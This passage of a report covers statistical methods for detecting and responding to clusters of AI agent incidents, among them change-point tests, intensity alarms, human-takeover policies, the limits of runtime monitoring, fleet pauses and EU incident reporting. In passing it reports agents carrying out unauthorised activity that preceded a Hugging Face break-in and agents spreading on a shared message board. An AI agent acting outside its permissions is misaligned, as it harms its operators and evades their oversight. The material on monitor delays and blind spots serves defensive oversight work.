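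*Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) develops a cumulative-sum test for changes in how strongly several sources trigger one another. The paper compares how quickly this test and three alternatives detect a change in simulated networks of 8 and 100 sources, with the average time between false alarms held equal. The cumulative-sum test was fastest and a simple count of recent events was slowest. The other two methods, which do not require the operator to specify the change in advance, were in between.

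The delay grew roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds a roughly fixed amount to the delay.

The test still worked well when Wang and colleagues assumed a change half or twice the size of the real one, or got some of the affected links wrong, but it could fail when they got all of them wrong. They suggest running several tests at once, each for a different type of change, so that the one that goes off also shows what went wrong.

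An AI operator may have too little data for this method. The best window for the simple count in the 8-source network would have held roughly 500 to 1,000 background events, while the coding agent has only 3 a year. The intended time between false alarms also depends on the fitted baseline, and the branching ratio estimated from the twelve-incident log could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3. The test is better suited to minor errors and blocked actions because they are far more common. Simpler versions can also miss small outbreaks. In the hospital study, cumulative sums with a negative binomial baseline found only five of the seven sporadic outbreaks.

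### An alarm on the current intensity

An operator who wants to know whether more incidents are likely soon can set an alarm threshold on the Hawkes intensity. Calculating the intensity requires the time of each recent incident and estimates of the background rate, the branching ratio and the kernel.

For the Hawkes version of the coding agent, one isolated incident raises the intensity from 3 to 42 a year, so an alarm at 30 would go off after every incident. Setting off an alarm at 60 would take two incidents less than about five and a half days apart. About 36% of isolated incidents would be followed by another that soon, so the alarm would go off at least once a year even if the agent hadn't changed.

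These alarms are useful even though they are frequent. The chance of another incident within a week is 41% after one isolated incident and 63% after two on the same day, compared with less than 6% in a quiet period. The operator can choose the alarm level by deciding what probability justifies calling in an engineer.

This method works less well when incidents are discovered late. Three weeks after an incident, its contribution to the intensity has fallen from 39 a year to about 2, so an operator who learns of it then has missed most of the dangerous period. The intensity also depends heavily on the kernel. If an incident's real influence has a long tail, an exponential kernel will make the danger seem to pass too soon. If a faulty update is causing the incidents, the danger lasts until someone fixes the update, regardless of the kernel.

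### What a faster response is worth

A fast response can prevent triggered incidents. Suppose the operator ends an incident's influence after a delay D, for example by deleting the false note it left behind. Only the offspring that would have come before D still occur. With an exponential kernel and an average triggering delay d, the branching ratio becomes

n(D) = n × [1 − exp(−D/d)],

and the incident rate becomes μ/(1 − n(D)). For the coding agent, with μ at 3 a year, n at 0.75 and d at one week:

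| Response time D | Incidents a year | Long-run dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 12.0 | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 11.4 | 14 |
| 2 weeks | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 1 week | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 days | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 day | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Responding to an incident after four weeks prevents almost no further incidents. Responding after one week instead prevents almost 6 a year, and responding after one day prevents another 2.4. Even faster responses would prevent few more, because the 3 background incidents occur regardless of response time. Operators should therefore investigate each incident promptly and use limits on counts mainly to find out whether the long-run rate has changed.

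The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Triggering, not a shared cause, produces all the clustering.
- The response ends the incident's influence completely. A false note may already have spread to other files.
- The operator finds every incident, and D runs from the moment it occurs. If half go unnoticed, responding to the rest within a day leaves 5.2 incidents a year instead of 3.3.
- The response is fast compared with the triggering. If triggered incidents follow after an hour on average, a one-day response leaves the rate at almost 12 a year.

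The last assumption is doubtful for agents that communicate directly. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the main July message board within a few hours, so a one-day response would have come too late to stop the early spread.

Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay but not eliminate it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of developers' agents and can stop a conversation. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. For some request types, the system can send an alert but cannot stop the agent. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions and, after a stop, to check what the agent has already changed.

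### When a person should take over

Supervision is another way to weaken triggering, but it costs money. To study when it is worth the cost, Yan and colleagues simulated an AI agent working on a project, where its errors trigger further errors. A control policy determines when a person takes over, how carefully that person checks the work, and when the agent gets control back. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning to balance project quality against risk, running costs and a fee for each handover.

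They then trained separate policies for weaker and stronger triggering. The table shows runs that began with the AI in control.

| Strength of triggering | Time under human control | Incidents per run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of baseline | 0.9% | 5.6 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.4 |
| One and a half times baseline | 73.6% | 5.1 |

The number of incidents fell slightly as triggering grew stronger, because people were in control more of the time. An operator who looked only at incident counts could conclude that the third agent was the safest and reduce its supervision, even though it needed supervision most.

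The cost of human control affected the policy about as much as risk did. When the fixed cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. Because the policy balanced costs against benefits, it allowed more incidents when preventing them became expensive. A company with a fixed risk budget would have to impose that limit separately.

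Information about when past errors occurred helped the policy. In runs that began under human control, the full policy scored better than leaving a person in charge throughout, while a version that received the error count but not the timing scored worse. Timing information did not help two other learning methods, so the benefit may depend on how the researchers trained the policy.

The simulation assumes that checking reduces triggering and that the supervisor learns of every error immediately. Yan and colleagues note that if errors take time to detect, more could build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. Handovers happen after a random delay, so the policy cannot replace an emergency stop. The percentages are based on one set of invented costs and are not targets for a real company.

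### Can monitoring prevent irreversible failures?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring an AI system while it runs cannot lower the risk of failures that are instantaneous and irreversible, such as a payment that nobody can recall. In their model, these failures arrive at a constant rate Λ, which depends only on what the agent is able to do. The chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − exp(−ΛT),

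however many monitors the operator has and however quickly they work. If Λ is 1% a month, the chance over a year is about 11%. Removing half of the dangerous permissions would cut it to about 6%, but adding monitors would leave it at 11%.

They show that monitoring works for gradual failures if detection and reaction together take less time than the failure takes to cross the safety limit. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing would exceed its limit after 20 seconds. By their formula, a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds on average, which leaves time to act, while one that checks every 30 seconds takes about 17 minutes.

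Extra monitors help little if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten monitors leaves 55% of the error variance of a single monitor, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%.

The argument about irreversible failures follows almost directly from its central assumption that nothing the operator does while the agent is running affects Λ. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge how much depends on this assumption and defend it by arguing that an operator learns of an instantaneous failure only after it has happened. That is convincing for a faulty update that makes every agent send a wrong payment in the same second.

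It is less convincing when failures cluster, because earlier incidents can serve as a warning. Suppose the risk of an irreversible failure is 0.1% a month in normal periods but 20% a month during a burst of smaller incidents, and there is one month-long burst a year. The yearly risk is about 21%. If the operator stops the agent three days into each burst and keeps it stopped until the burst would have ended, the risk falls to about 3%. Monitoring cannot remove the remaining risk, which comes from normal periods and the first three days of the burst. Nagaraj and Lee let the risk vary in this way but assume that the operator cannot influence when the dangerous periods occur or how much risk they carry.

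OpenAI's staff also had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, having noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity weeks earlier. Using those warnings better might have prevented the break-in.

The assumption also fails if an action takes time to become final. With a one-hour delay on payments, a monitor that needs ten minutes has a chance to stop a bad one. Nagaraj and Lee agree but classify the delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. Operators should remove the irreversible permissions that an agent does not need and put a delay or an approval step on the rest, so that monitoring has time to work.

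### Pausing a whole fleet after one incident

After an incident in one agent, the operator has to decide whether to stop the others while engineers look for the cause. If the main worry is a shared fault, a pause is worthwhile on average when

s × q × c > cost of pausing one agent.

- s is the chance that the incident came from a shared fault.
- q is the chance that such a fault would make any other given agent fail before engineers find it.
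- c is the cost of one incident.

For example, if s is 5%, q is 50% and an incident costs $5,000, a pause saves an average of $125 per agent, so it is worthwhile if the lost work costs less than $125 per agent. If an incident costs $1 million, the average saving is $25,000 per agent.

Fleet size does not appear in the formula because the savings and the cost of a pause both grow with it. It still matters if the company could not survive the worst case. With 1,000 agents, a shared fault in the first example would cost about $2.5 million at once. A small company might pause to avoid that loss, even if pausing loses money on average.

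A second incident can change the decision. Suppose a fleet of 100 agents averages one ordinary incident a month in total, and a shared fault would almost certainly cause a second incident within a day. Without a shared fault, a second incident would follow within a day only about 3% of the time. If another agent does fail within a day, the chance of a shared fault rises from 5% to about 62%, and the average saving from a pause rises from $125 to about $1,500 per agent. If a day passes without a second incident, a shared fault of this kind becomes very unlikely. Waiting for a second incident is reasonable when failures do little harm and can be reversed, but not when one more could be catastrophic.

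If the first incident triggered the second, the operator can cut the connection between the two agents, for example by blocking a shared file or revoking a leaked password. If a shared fault caused both, it is often enough to pause only the agents that might have it, provided the operator knows which agents have the same model version, tools or credentials.

Engineers need to remove the cause before restarting the agents. Otherwise the failures can return, as the message board of OpenAI's agents did in July. Restarting a few agents first would limit the damage if engineers have missed something.

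### Reporting linked incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The general limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The article has no separate deadline for a cluster of linked incidents, so a provider that waits to see how large a cluster becomes could miss the deadline for the first incident.

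Some chains of failures develop well before these limits expire. With the coding agent's average triggering delay of one week, about 88% of an incident's direct offspring would occur within 15 days. A regulator that received the report on the last day could do little to prevent them. Article 73 lets providers send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so a provider can report the first incident early and add the linked ones as it finds them.

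### When a quiet period justifies relaxing

After a cluster, an operator may want to know whether it is over. In a Hawkes model with an exponential kernel, the chance that recent incidents will still trigger another after a quiet period s is

1 − exp(−n × k × exp(−s/d)),

where k is the number of incidents that happened together just before the quiet period.

For the coding agent, this chance falls below 5% about 19 days after a single incident and about 30 days after five on the same day. Each doubling of the number of incidents adds about five days. With the power-law kernel described earlier, the wait after a single incident would be about 14 weeks, so an operator who does not know how quickly an incident's influence fades should be cautious about short waiting periods.

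It takes much longer to show that the agent has become safer in the long run than to show that a cluster has ended, because the coding agent would have a quiet quarter nearly half the time even while using its whole risk budget. An operator might reasonably end an emergency pause after a month but wait a year before giving the agent new permissions.

A quiet period under supervision is also weak evidence of how the agent would behave without it. If a person approved every database change in October, a month without deletions shows only that the agent and the person were safe together. To learn about the agent alone, the operator has to relax one restriction at a time, starting with reversible actions in a few deployments, and count only the use under the new conditions.
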